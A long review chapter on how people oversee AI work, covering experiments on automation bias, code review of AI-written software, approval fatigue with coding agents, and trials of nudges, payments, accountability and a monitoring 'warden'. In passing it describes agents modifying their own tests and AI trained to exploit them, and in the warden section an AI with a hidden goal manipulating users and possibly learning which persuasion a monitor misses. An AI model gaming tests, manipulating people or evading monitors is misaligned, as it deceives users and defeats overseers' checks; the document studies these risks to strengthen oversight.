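After the raters saw the AI's genuine scores, their own scores were closer to the reference scores and to one another. Dong and colleagues take the greater agreement as evidence that the AI made the raters' judgements more consistent. That may be right, but people who see the same score tend to agree more even when it is wrong. The study had no group that scored the videos twice without AI, so practice could also have contributed.

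In a small trial reported in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used a single AI critique to score a paper that reviewers for a machine-learning conference had originally given 3, 6, 6 and 8. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The average fell only from 5.75 to 5.25, but the range shrank from five points to one. With so few scores, the narrower range could be due to chance, but it would also be expected if all four people anchored on the same critique.

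Scores like these don't show whether the reviewers accepted good criticisms or bad ones. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a more informative design, in which 45 scientists judged whether each criticism of a paper from the Nature family of journals was correct, whether it mattered and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. Two AI reviewers can look equally competent overall even when one exaggerates minor faults and the other misses a flaw in the method that any specialist would catch.

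## Code review and AI research as practised

Programmers check AI's work every day as part of their jobs, and much of this checking leaves a record. Researchers can therefore study it through interviews, usage logs and the public history of software projects, as well as through experiments.

### Experiments with programmers

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an early experiment on whether people notice security holes in code that an AI suggests. The researchers gave 47 people five short security tasks. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and only 15 per cent were professionals. The researchers randomly gave 33 of them access to OpenAI's Codex, a model now long out of date, and the other 14 worked without AI.

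The group with Codex wrote secure code less often on four of the five tasks. For example, 36 per cent of them wrote database code that an attacker could hijack by entering commands in place of a name, compared with 7 per cent of the group without AI. Another task resembled the "safedir" program that CriticGPT reviewed. Codex often made the same kind of mistake, checking only how a file's path began. On that task, 12 per cent of the group with Codex produced a secure answer, compared with 29 per cent of the group without AI.

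The control group had only 14 people, so these differences are uncertain. After Perry and colleagues adjusted for experience and for running several tests, no single task showed a significant effect, and the effect across all five narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.056$). *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) cites an experiment by Sandoval and colleagues in which programs written in C with an assistant had only about 10 per cent more security bugs. Perry's C task also showed no clear difference between the groups.

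The group with Codex was also more confident, on average, that its code was secure. Participants in this group whose answers were insecure trusted Codex more than those whose answers were secure (average ratings of 4.0 and 1.5 on the "safedir" task). One participant who was weak at JavaScript "trusted the machine to know more than I did". This doesn't prove that trust caused the mistakes, because someone who knows about security can notice a flaw in Codex's code and trust Codex less as a result. Participants with security experience copied 9 per cent of Codex's suggestions on an encryption task, while the rest copied 22 per cent. Experience made no such difference on a task about signing messages.

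Reviewing existing code is closer to what an overseer does. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience to review small programs with planted faults, such as a conversion to hexadecimal that used base 8 instead of 16. Each developer did up to three reviews under different conditions: from scratch, starting from a review by GPT-4, and starting from a list of every planted fault, which the researchers presented as automatic output.

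| Starting point | Share of planted faults in the final review | Faults of any kind reported (mean) | Different lines commented on, all reviews | Minutes per review (mean) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% (median) | 7.7 | 484 | 42 |
| GPT-4's review | 50% (median) | 11.8 | 371 | 56 |
| List of all planted faults | Usually 100% | 9.6 | 407 | 57 |

GPT-4's reviews already contained 42 per cent of the planted faults on average, so the developers who started from them added very little. If they had also found half of what GPT-4 missed, as developers working alone found half of all the faults, their reviews would have contained about 71 per cent. This assumes that the faults GPT-4 missed were no harder for people than the others, which is generous, but it is still a long way from 71 to 50. Most of the additional comments concerned minor matters. The AI's help saved no time, since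 developers had to read its comments and check them against the code. (The apparent increase in time was not statistically significant.)

Developers kept 89 per cent of the issues that GPT-4 reported. Many of these issues were real, so keeping them wasn't necessarily over-reliance. The more worrying change was that developers concentrated on the lines GPT-4 had commented on and neglected the rest of the program, which is what Requarth feared from AI comments on grant proposals.

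The effect on reviewers' attention may have little to do with AI. Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment in which 106 participants, most of them professionals, were more likely to find bugs in the files that came first. In Tufano and colleagues' own study, developers with more years of programming experience found no more of the planted faults but were slightly more confident in their reviews. The study had only 24 reviews in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of experience.

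### How experienced developers save time

The reviewers in that experiment had a few hundred lines to read, whereas a coding agent at work may change dozens of files in an afternoon. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers who regularly use such agents, 12 of them at Microsoft, the researchers' employer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) relies on these interviews to argue that current agents wear down the people who supervise them. Passi worked on both papers, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

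Several developers judged an agent's work by its plan. One told the interviewers, "I just look at the plan," and did not care what the agent did in between. Plans are quicker to read than code, but agents do not always follow them. A developer quoted in *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) found agents "pretty bad at preserving product direction over time". An agent can also follow a good plan and get a detail wrong. A reviewer would rightly approve a plan for the "safedir" program to open files only from that folder, but the plan would not show whether the code did this correctly.

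Developers also read test results in place of code. One thought that people could treat the code as "a complete black box" if they took full responsibility for the tests. Tests are a better check than a plan because they run the program, but they reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for. One of Perry's participants submitted an insecure program for signing messages after testing it and seeing it pass. Training can teach an AI to exploit this weakness, as it did in Wen's study. Agents may also modify their own tests, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out.

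Others skimmed function names and the agent's summary of its changes, and looked more closely if something seemed odd. This can catch an unnecessary function, but an agent that has misunderstood its task will probably give a summary based on the same misunderstanding.

Developers also deferred when they knew little about the technology. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the code "looked legit". Another simply trusted the agent about unfamiliar software libraries. These developers were experienced, but they knew little more than a novice about what they had to check. One participant gave the same prompt to two agents and felt safer when they agreed. Agreement between agents is weaker evidence if both tend to make the same mistakes, as the best AI judges did.

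Dhanorkar and colleagues consider these shortcuts necessary because there is more material than anyone can read. Their interviews can't show how many faults were missed. Reading everything would not have caught every fault either, since the reviewers in Tufano's study read whole programs and still missed about half of the planted faults.

In a survey of 21 experienced developers for *Hedwig* (2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review and 12 about losing their understanding of their own code. Even so, 11 preferred an AI agent to check in with them only at key milestones.

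### What people approve and what they stop

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission requests.

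That number is weak evidence on its own, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99 per cent of commands if one in a hundred were dangerous. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the agent in a test environment. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why about five in six testers missed the command early in a session.

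An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers refused only six of the 116 that it allowed. Adding a human check would therefore have raised the catch rate by just over half a percentage point.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check the default, which also lets its agents run for longer. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a developer might read more carefully when a command could delete their company's database. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work. The experiment's evidence that manual approval does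 little is stronger than the session data's evidence that the automated check prevents harm.

People seem to be more attentive when an agent asks them to approve a plan than when it asks for permission. They reject 39 per cent of plans but only 3 per cent of permission requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and found that people made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. An AI model inferred these percentages from the transcripts, which can't show whether a person who stated a decision had got the idea from the agent.

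Deciding what to measure is part of planning, so control over plans could in principle protect people from slanted choices like those in the Greenfields trial. But developers in *The Work Behind Delegation* often wrote their plans with an agent's help, and the agent could sway them, as happened to the Greenfields analysts.

Experienced users give agents more freedom but also interrupt them more. The Decoder reports that new users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rise with experience, from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is everything the agent does in response to one prompt). Anthropic published these figures in February 2026, and The Greek Courier's *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces them. The figures suggest that people stop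 approving each step and start watching for problems.

Experienced users may interrupt more often without watching more closely. A user who has turned approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which give them more chances to interrupt. In Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions, a prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions and one from a novice about five. Some users may also have turned approvals off because they never liked the default setting.

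Data from outside Anthropic confirm that users often intervene. In *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, users of Claude Code interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 per cent of turns. These objections don't measure how well people check for hidden faults, because someone can object to a misplaced button without having read any code.

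### Review comments in open-source projects

Open-source projects publish their code and usually the discussion around it. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and colleagues can comment on individual lines before someone merges it. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) used these records to look for signs of declining attention. They studied 2,135 code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI, comparing the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

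By the second quarter of 2026, about 17 per cent of pull requests contained traces of AI use, such as a note that Claude had helped to write the code. The true share is higher, because many uses of AI leave no trace. The median regular contributor submitted 183 per cent more code than in early 2024. Even contributors with no traces of AI submitted more than twice as much, which suggests that many of them were using it too.

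The share of pull requests that another person reviewed hardly changed. It stayed close to 80 per cent where there was no trace of AI and was typically about 8 points lower where there was one, but that gap disappeared when Bodkin and colleagues weighted projects by number of contributors. Comments on individual lines changed much more. The table compares merged pull requests that a person had reviewed, and its last two rows are calculated from the paper's monthly counts.

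| | Early 2024 | June 2026, no trace of AI | June 2026, trace of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | 1.44 |
| Average lines per pull request | 366 | 603 | 772 |
| Average comments per pull request | 1.45 | 1.10 | 1.11 |

Comments per line fell by more than half, but comments per pull request fell by only about a quarter, so most of the per-line decline comes from longer pull requests. If the added lines are as likely to contain faults as the old ones, reviewers are giving each line less scrutiny. But if many of the added lines are tests or generated files, which the study counted like any other code, reviewers may have good reason to skip them.

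Reviewers may also have less to say because automatic tools have removed the trivial faults, or because they agreed on the design with the author beforehand. The count excludes the general remarks that reviewers write at the end. A reviewer can also read 600 lines carefully and find nothing wrong. Bodkin and colleagues accept that such figures are only a reason to investigate, and propose testing directly whether developers understand their work.

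The timing also makes it hard to attribute the decline in review comments to AI alone. By October 2025, comments per line had already fallen by 28 per cent on pull requests without a trace of AI, when only about 3 per cent of all pull requests showed any trace of AI. Either much of the AI use left no trace or something else had changed. New projects can't explain the decline, because it was similar in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter.

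Review did become rarer for 42 accounts that merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, apparently with automation. People reviewed about half of these accounts' merged pull requests in early 2024 and 20 per cent in June 2026. Over roughly the same period, the accounts' share of all merged pull requests rose from about 5 to 15 per cent. In the 332 continuously active repositories, people still reviewed 44 per cent of these accounts' merged pull requests in June 2026, so most of the fall came from newer or less regularly active projects.

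### What laboratories report about their own work

AI companies keep most of their code private but publish some figures on how they produce it. Bodkin and colleagues cite Google's statement that AI generates 75 per cent of its new code, which engineers then approve. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the share at his company at 80 per cent, and Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code it merged. None of these figures measures how closely anyone reads the code.

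Anthropic also reported that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its research and development work by August 2026. "Leading" means the AI completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output. This oversight could be careful or limited to glancing at a summary.

Bodkin and colleagues quote several people who describe reading less code. Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore," and said that researchers increasingly depend on models "even to perceive the world". Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI researcher, said that staff had no real choice but to ask another copy of the model to read what the first had produced. Roon also said that one or one and a half model generations earlier, people were still reading the code. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks "and I realize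 I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has described the steps by which organisations adopt AI, and placed Anthropic on the third and "pushing toward" the fourth. At the third step, automatic reviews do much of the checking and people intervene only for exceptions. At the fourth, AI starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands of them run at once.

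Bodkin and colleagues chose these few people's remarks to support an argument for stricter checks, so the remarks don't show how common the practice is. But these people work at the companies that build the agents and know the agents' faults better than most users do, so ignorance of the technology probably isn't why they don't read its code. A flaw in training code could also be harder to fix than one in ordinary software, because it can become part of a model, and removing it may mean training the model again.

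### Why reviewers stop reading

Suppose a developer approves a 3,000-line change from an AI agent without reading it. The developer may trust the agent, have too many other changes to review, lack the skill to follow the code, or work for a company that rewards speed. The approval looks the same in the project's history in each case, but the remedies differ. More time, for example, would help a developer who has too many changes to review but not one who sees no need to check.

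Volume alone can explain much of why developers stop reading every line of AI-written code. Tufano's programs averaged about 250 lines, and developers without AI help took 42 minutes to review one, or roughly 360 lines an hour. A developer quoted in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* went from a few hundred lines of new code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000 after adopting agents. At 360 lines an hour, reviewing that much would take between 28 and 56 hours a week, and the reviewer would still miss many of the faults. Even a developer who distrusted AI completely would have to stop reading every line. Developers also told Dhanorkar and colleagues that they had to review the code again whenever the agent fixed something, because the fix might have changed other parts.

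The volume of material to review can't explain why so many of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command early in a session, when they had seen few requests and could have read the command in seconds. Misplaced trust is a natural explanation, but the testers may not have cared about a system that wasn't theirs. The other evidence that trust is to blame is mostly correlational. For example, people who wrote insecure code trusted Codex more. A better test would give reviewers the same amount of code from agents with different track records, as Dell'Acqua did with AI recommendations for recruiters. If reviewers missed more faults from the agent with the better record, trust would be the likely cause.

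Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), in which developers who used AI while learning a new software library ended up worse at understanding, reading and debugging code. Those developers failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had. Mitchell and colleagues argue that experienced people lose skills too, drawing on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves operators out of practice when they have to take over. Such a loss is plausible for programmers, but none of the code-review studies here followed experienced reviewers for long enough to see whether they got worse.

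A developer can also stay skilled but lose their understanding of a particular program. One of Dhanorkar's participants wanted to change a font size and spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code, because an agent had written it. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* describes an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people complete an initial task but left them understanding the code less. Most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend the program without the agent.

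Commercial pressure affects review mainly by increasing the volume of work. A company could run only as many agents as its staff can review, but few would want to if their competitors did not. Anthropic promotes its automated check partly by saying that business customers who use it ship about 25 per cent more pull requests, and has predicted that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that watching and criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast". A reviewer under this pressure may approve work without reading it, even if the AI does not impress them.

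The causes also reinforce one another. A company that wants more code runs more agents, so its developers read a smaller share of the code. They then know less about their own program and have to rely more on the agents to explain it. Selsam wrote that his colleagues were losing "the ability and the will" to take real ownership of research that models drive.

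## Trials of ways to make reviewers think before they agree

Some reviewers, like the Anthropic testers who approved a dangerous command, have time to check and might only need a push to think at the right moment. Researchers have designed trials that make people answer before they see the AI's view, tell them how often the AI is wrong, pay them for accuracy, hold them responsible for errors, or give them a second AI that warns of manipulation. Most of these trials involved lay people, but the main test of accountability involved pilots, and the trial of accuracy reminders is for physicians.

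### Suspicion and discernment

A measure can stop people accepting wrong advice by making them more suspicious, so that they reject more advice of every kind, or by making them better at telling wrong advice from right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) uses "appropriate reliance" only for people who can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 800 are right. A reviewer rejects 40 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. Two interventions each raise the share of wrong recommendations rejected to 60 per cent, one by making the reviewer more suspicious of all recommendations and the other by making the reviewer better at telling wrong ones from right ones.

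| | Before | More suspicion | More discernment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations rejected (of 200) | 80 | 120 | 120 |
| Right recommendations rejected (of 800) | 80 | 175 | 80 |
| Correct decisions | 800 | 745 | 840 |

With either measure, the reviewer accepts 80 wrong recommendations instead of 120. The two would look equally successful in a trial that reported only over-reliance, although one reduces the number of correct decisions by 55 and the other increases it by 40.

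Signal detection theory, which came up earlier as a model of debate judges, measures discernment as

$$d' = z(h) - z(f),$$

where $h$ is the catch rate, $f$ is the false alarm rate and $z$ converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve (50 per cent becomes 0, 60 per cent 0.25 and 10 per cent −1.28). The reviewer starts with a $d'$ of 1.03. The suspicious reviewer's is still 1.03, because they have only lowered the amount of evidence they need before rejecting something. The discerning reviewer's is 1.53.

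Making reviewers suspicious looks more effective in experiments than in ordinary use, because experimenters have the AI give wrong recommendations so often. If half the recommendations in the example were wrong, suspicion would raise the reviewer's share of correct decisions from 65 to 69 per cent.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) reports an experiment that tested for both effects. Its 400 online participants answered logic questions from a law-school admission test and estimated quantities from images, first alone and then again after seeing a language model's advice. The advice came with a disclaimer, with its uncertain parts highlighted, or with the answer implied instead of stated. These measures reduced over-reliance but generally did not improve appropriate reliance. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

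### Answering first, waiting or asking

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that interrupt a quick, habitual judgement as someone makes it. The idea comes from medicine, where examples include checklists and a pause before settling on a diagnosis. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a suitable replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time and otherwise suggested removing a harmless one.

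Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs: they made their own choice first and could then revise it, waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove. The last row follows from the other two.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
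| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered 19 of the 41 percentage points of accuracy that people had lost by seeing its suggestion. With forcing, people still chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48 per cent of the time, down from 64 per cent. Over 100 questions, forcing would gain about five correct choices where the AI was wrong and lose about four where it was right. The loss is small enough that it could be chance, but if real, it would explain why overall accuracy hardly changed. If the estimates of both the gain and the loss are accurate, forcing would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 79 per cent of the time.

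The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment can't show whether answering first works better than waiting. Extra time alone may do little to stop people from following wrong advice. In a 2026 study by Shaw and Nave, 485 people solved reasoning puzzles with an AI set up to give some wrong answers. When they consulted it, people with unlimited time followed 75 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 72 per cent for those with a 30-second limit.

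A 30-second wait matters little for a difficult diagnosis, but a developer who approves 200 requests a day would spend 100 minutes waiting. Buçinca's participants also found the forcing designs slightly more complex. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, so a company that chooses its interface by user satisfaction would probably remove the forcing designs.

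Buçinca and colleagues suggest making reviewers think first only where this is likely to improve the decision, based partly on the AI's uncertainty. This would save time, but it would not help with confident errors, which made up over half of the AI's mistakes in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study.

They also warn that forcing mainly helps people with a high "need for cognition", who enjoy effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, these people chose both the right ingredient to remove and the right replacement 11 per cent of the time with forcing, up from 2 per cent without it, while other people improved only from 3 to 6 per cent. But the two groups improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to remove (from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent), so the evidence for a difference is weak.

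Results from other settings are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing measures did not reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which forcing may have worsened automation bias, and mentions alert fatigue among physicians.

For experts, the evidence on answering first is mixed. Clinicians in the dermatology study did worse with wrong advice if it came before their own diagnosis. But the Greenfields analysts who had taken a position often abandoned it when the agent disagreed. Professionals may also skip the step. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial in which 70 US physicians used AI as either a first or a second opinion. Six of them, all in the second-opinion group, didn't follow the procedure on every case. Some gave the AI only the case description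 and not their own responses.

Answering first also requires an overseer who can produce an answer. An overseer can't write a 3,000-line program before reviewing the agent's version, and one with no idea of the answer will only write down a guess. A short pause for thought is more useful when checking is easier than doing the task. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations reduced over-reliance only in that situation. The paper also cites a study in which splitting a data analysis into editable subgoals and assumptions helped users check and steer the work. A list of assumptions could have helped the Greenfields analysts, because it would have shown them that they had a choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost.

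### An accuracy reminder and a coloured signal

Forcing prompts people to think harder without telling them which advice to doubt. After finding that planted errors lowered physicians' scores, Qazi and colleagues designed a second trial that gives physicians some of this information. The registration of *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* lists an estimated 50 physicians in Pakistan who are trained to use language models. They would have about 75 minutes for six written cases with ready-made recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which would contain deliberate, clinically significant errors.

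Half the physicians, chosen at random, were to see the recommendations as plain text. The others would also see two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets, to remind them that it makes mistakes. The second was a colour for each recommendation, based on the average confidence in it of three AI models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1). Red meant the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange that it was above that but below 100 per cent, and green that all three models were completely confident. Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in would score the diagnosis, the evidence for and against it, and the next steps.

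The registration dates from before enrolment began, so it contains no results. The design still limits what any result could mean.

The accuracy figure is the $p$ that an overseer needs to decide which doubts to act on. But an average from standard datasets may not apply to the physician's current patient, and a high figure could encourage the physician to agree with the AI.

The colours can improve discernment only if right and wrong advice get different colours. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80 per cent. If the three models report confidence of 95, 85 and 45 per cent, the average is 75 and the physician sees red. If all three report 99 per cent, the physician sees orange, as they would for an average of 81. Green may be so rare that most sound advice carries a warning, which would make physicians more suspicious.

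The planted errors may also be easier for the models to detect than ChatGPT's own. One of the three raters is GPT-5.1 itself, and whatever led it to make a mistake could also make it confident in that mistake. The signal would then be least useful on the errors that matter in practice.

Half of the recommendations are wrong, so physicians could raise their average score just by being more suspicious of all of them, as in the example above. To show discernment, the nudged physicians would have to do better than the others on the three flawed cases and about as well on the three sound ones. Even then, it would be unclear which cue had helped, because everyone in the nudged group sees both.

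Other experiments have had mixed results from showing people an AI's confidence. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), seeing the AI's confidence led people to follow right advice more and wrong advice less. In the fact-checking study, crowdworkers who saw it did worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong. One possible reason is that those sentences came from a set on which the AI was unsure, so its confidence may have done little to help people spot the wrong ones.

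### Paying for right answers

People who could check an AI's answer but don't bother may do so if they are paid. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested this as part of five online experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Some could get AI advice, which was almost always wrong.

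In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people with AI declined 6 per cent. In the second, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent. The third, fourth and fifth experiments offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer and took away 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The third announced these terms once, while the fourth and fifth repeated them with every question. In the fifth, the AI's advice also appeared automatically.

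| Experiment | Declined, AI, no stakes | Declined, AI, stakes | Correct, AI, no stakes | Correct, AI, stakes | Correct, no AI, stakes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| Fourth | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Fifth | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% | 27% |

The money helped, but people with AI were still only about half as accurate as people without it. When people could choose whether to get advice, they asked for it somewhat less often if money was at stake (4.93 times out of six in the third experiment, compared with 5.44 when it wasn't).

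Stakes probably did little to make people decline to answer, since they give people a reason to act only on doubts they already have, and these people thought they knew the answer. In the third experiment, participants with AI and money at stake were 73.5 per cent confident on average. Someone that confident expects to gain 4.7 cents by answering. These participants actually lost about 6.4 cents per question, while those without AI lost 1.3.

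These experiments can't distinguish people who recognised the AI's errors from people who rejected its advice without thinking, because the AI was almost always wrong and both groups would do equally well. Marcoccia and colleagues chose the questions this way so that following the AI's advice could not be sensible delegation. They acknowledge that the effect might differ with an AI that is usually right.

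The £6 bonus that Recchia and colleagues offered in their experiment with GPT-3.5 made no difference. Participants could earn it only if another AI, after reading their conversation and imitating their questioning, improved its accuracy by ten percentage points on 72 similar questions. Half the participants knew about the bonus, and nobody earned it, though the best attempt raised the AI's accuracy from 75 to 84.9 per cent. Even participants who wanted the bonus may not have known how to earn it. The result doesn't contradict the film experiments, because the bonus did not reward right answers.

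Their main study offers a closer comparison. In its first round, 67 freelancers earned $17.50 per question with no reward for accuracy. In the second, another 39 earned the same plus $15 for each right answer. The control groups, which saw only GPT-4's answer and explanation, were 74 per cent accurate in both rounds. Those who also received GPT-4's research questions were 72 per cent accurate in the first round and 75 per cent in the second. This is weak evidence, because the instructions also changed between rounds and participants were not randomly assigned to them. But the result is unsurprising, since anyone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have scored 75 per cent, and paying for accuracy therefore gave participants little reason to disagree. Such payments reward deference more as the AI's advantage over the overseer grows.

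Payment can increase discernment when it is combined with feedback. In another experiment, Shaw and Nave gave 450 people reasoning puzzles and an AI to consult. About half received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. When participants consulted the AI, those with payment and feedback rejected 42 per cent of its wrong advice, compared with 20 per cent for the others. They also followed more of the AI's right advice, 92 per cent compared with 88. By the formula above, $d'$ was about 1.2 with payment and feedback and about 0.3 without.

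People with payment and feedback also solved more puzzles without AI, 64 per cent compared with 42. These puzzles have tempting wrong answers that most people can avoid with some effort, so motivation helps a lot. It would help less on questions about evidence law or Lojban. The experiment can't separate the effects of payment and feedback, and overseers of advanced AI often won't have feedback because nobody knows the right answer.

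All these payment experiments used lay participants. *How Incentives affect physicians' AI-assisted Decision Making*, a trial registered in April 2026, extends the question to physicians.

### Holding people responsible

Experts usually have stronger reasons to avoid mistakes than a payment of a few cents. A pilot or physician may have to explain an error to an employer or a court, and many organisations rely on this accountability when they require a named person to approve an AI's work.

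In an experiment published in 1998, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested how accountability affected pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits. The pilots flew scenarios in which they could err by missing a problem the automation had not reported or by following the automation when other instruments disagreed. The experimenters held some pilots more accountable than others, but this made no significant difference to performance.

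After the experiment, the researchers compared pilots by how accountable the pilots said they had felt. Those who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it against other information more often and made fewer errors. This may be because conscientious pilots both feel more accountable and check more, in which case assigning responsibility to a careless pilot would change little.

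Accountability could still work better in other settings. Pilots are used to being responsible for a flight, so making them accountable may have added little. Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), in *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, reported results from two groups of participants, again according to whether people perceived themselves as accountable. Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2000 experiment in which making people accountable for accuracy did reduce over-reliance on automated aids.

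The effect of accountability also depends on what reviewers are held accountable for. If a safety reviewer gets into trouble for every missed fault but never for rejecting good work, the easiest response is to reject more of everything. If the reviewer's manager trusts the AI, the reviewer may have to justify disagreeing with it, and accountability could increase deference. In either case, the reviewer faces no consequences for errors that nobody ever discovers, and training on human approval tends to leave such errors.

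Asking reviewers to justify their approval would not necessarily reveal whether they had checked, because a sincere account of a careful check can be wrong. Mosier's pilots sometimes "remembered" seeing cues that they expected but that had not been there.

### An AI that warns of manipulation

The measures so far try to help overseers make better use of their own judgement. An adversarial AI can manipulate that judgement over a whole conversation, and *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of cognitive forcing against such manipulation. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested a second AI that reads the conversation and privately warns the user when it detects manipulation. This "warden" can't block messages or see the first AI's private reasoning, and the user may ignore its warnings.

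In this trial, 120 lay people recruited online each made four decisions in conversation with an AI: which candidate to hire, which files to let a coding agent read, which strategy to present to a board, and which fund to invest in. In two of the conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. The AI in the conversations was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

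The adversarial AI got its way 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board presentation. The 19-point reduction for hiring was not statistically significant.

The warden also made people less likely to follow an AI that was honestly helping them, by 8.6 percentage points on average. In hiring, it often wrongly flagged discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as an attempt to steer the user. In the investment task, it flagged honest advice to maximise expected returns as potentially manipulative, which reinforced some people's existing risk aversion.

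Some of these false alarms were harmless. People who refused a coding agent access to a folder usually offered it the specific files it needed instead. In the board task, the warden even moved people towards the better choice when the AI was honest.

Since the warden reduced the success of manipulative advice much more than that of honest advice, it improved discernment as well as increasing suspicion. Whether it would make people's decisions better overall depends on how common manipulation is. If $a$ is the share of conversations with a manipulative AI and both kinds of wrong decision are equally harmful, the warden helps when

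$$35.0a > 8.6(1-a),$$

which means when $a$ is above about 20 per cent. In the experiment it was 50 per cent. If only one conversation in a hundred were manipulative, successful manipulation would have to be about 24 times as harmful as rejecting good advice. That is plausible for file access on a company's servers, but less so for choosing between two reasonable candidates.

The warden takes little of users' time, but they may come to defer to it. Participants rated their trust in it at 3.9 out of 5 on average. The experiment did not test how well they could later recognise manipulation without the warden, so their improved discernment may depend more on its help than on their own judgement.

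The warden was weaker than the AI it watched, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. In simulations with AI models in place of people, wardens much less capable than the adversary still cut its success rate by 21.2 percentage points on average. But these adversaries were ordinary models instructed to pursue a goal, and none had trained against a warden. An AI trained against a warden could learn which kinds of persuasion go unnoticed, as debaters can learn what a judge fails to notice.

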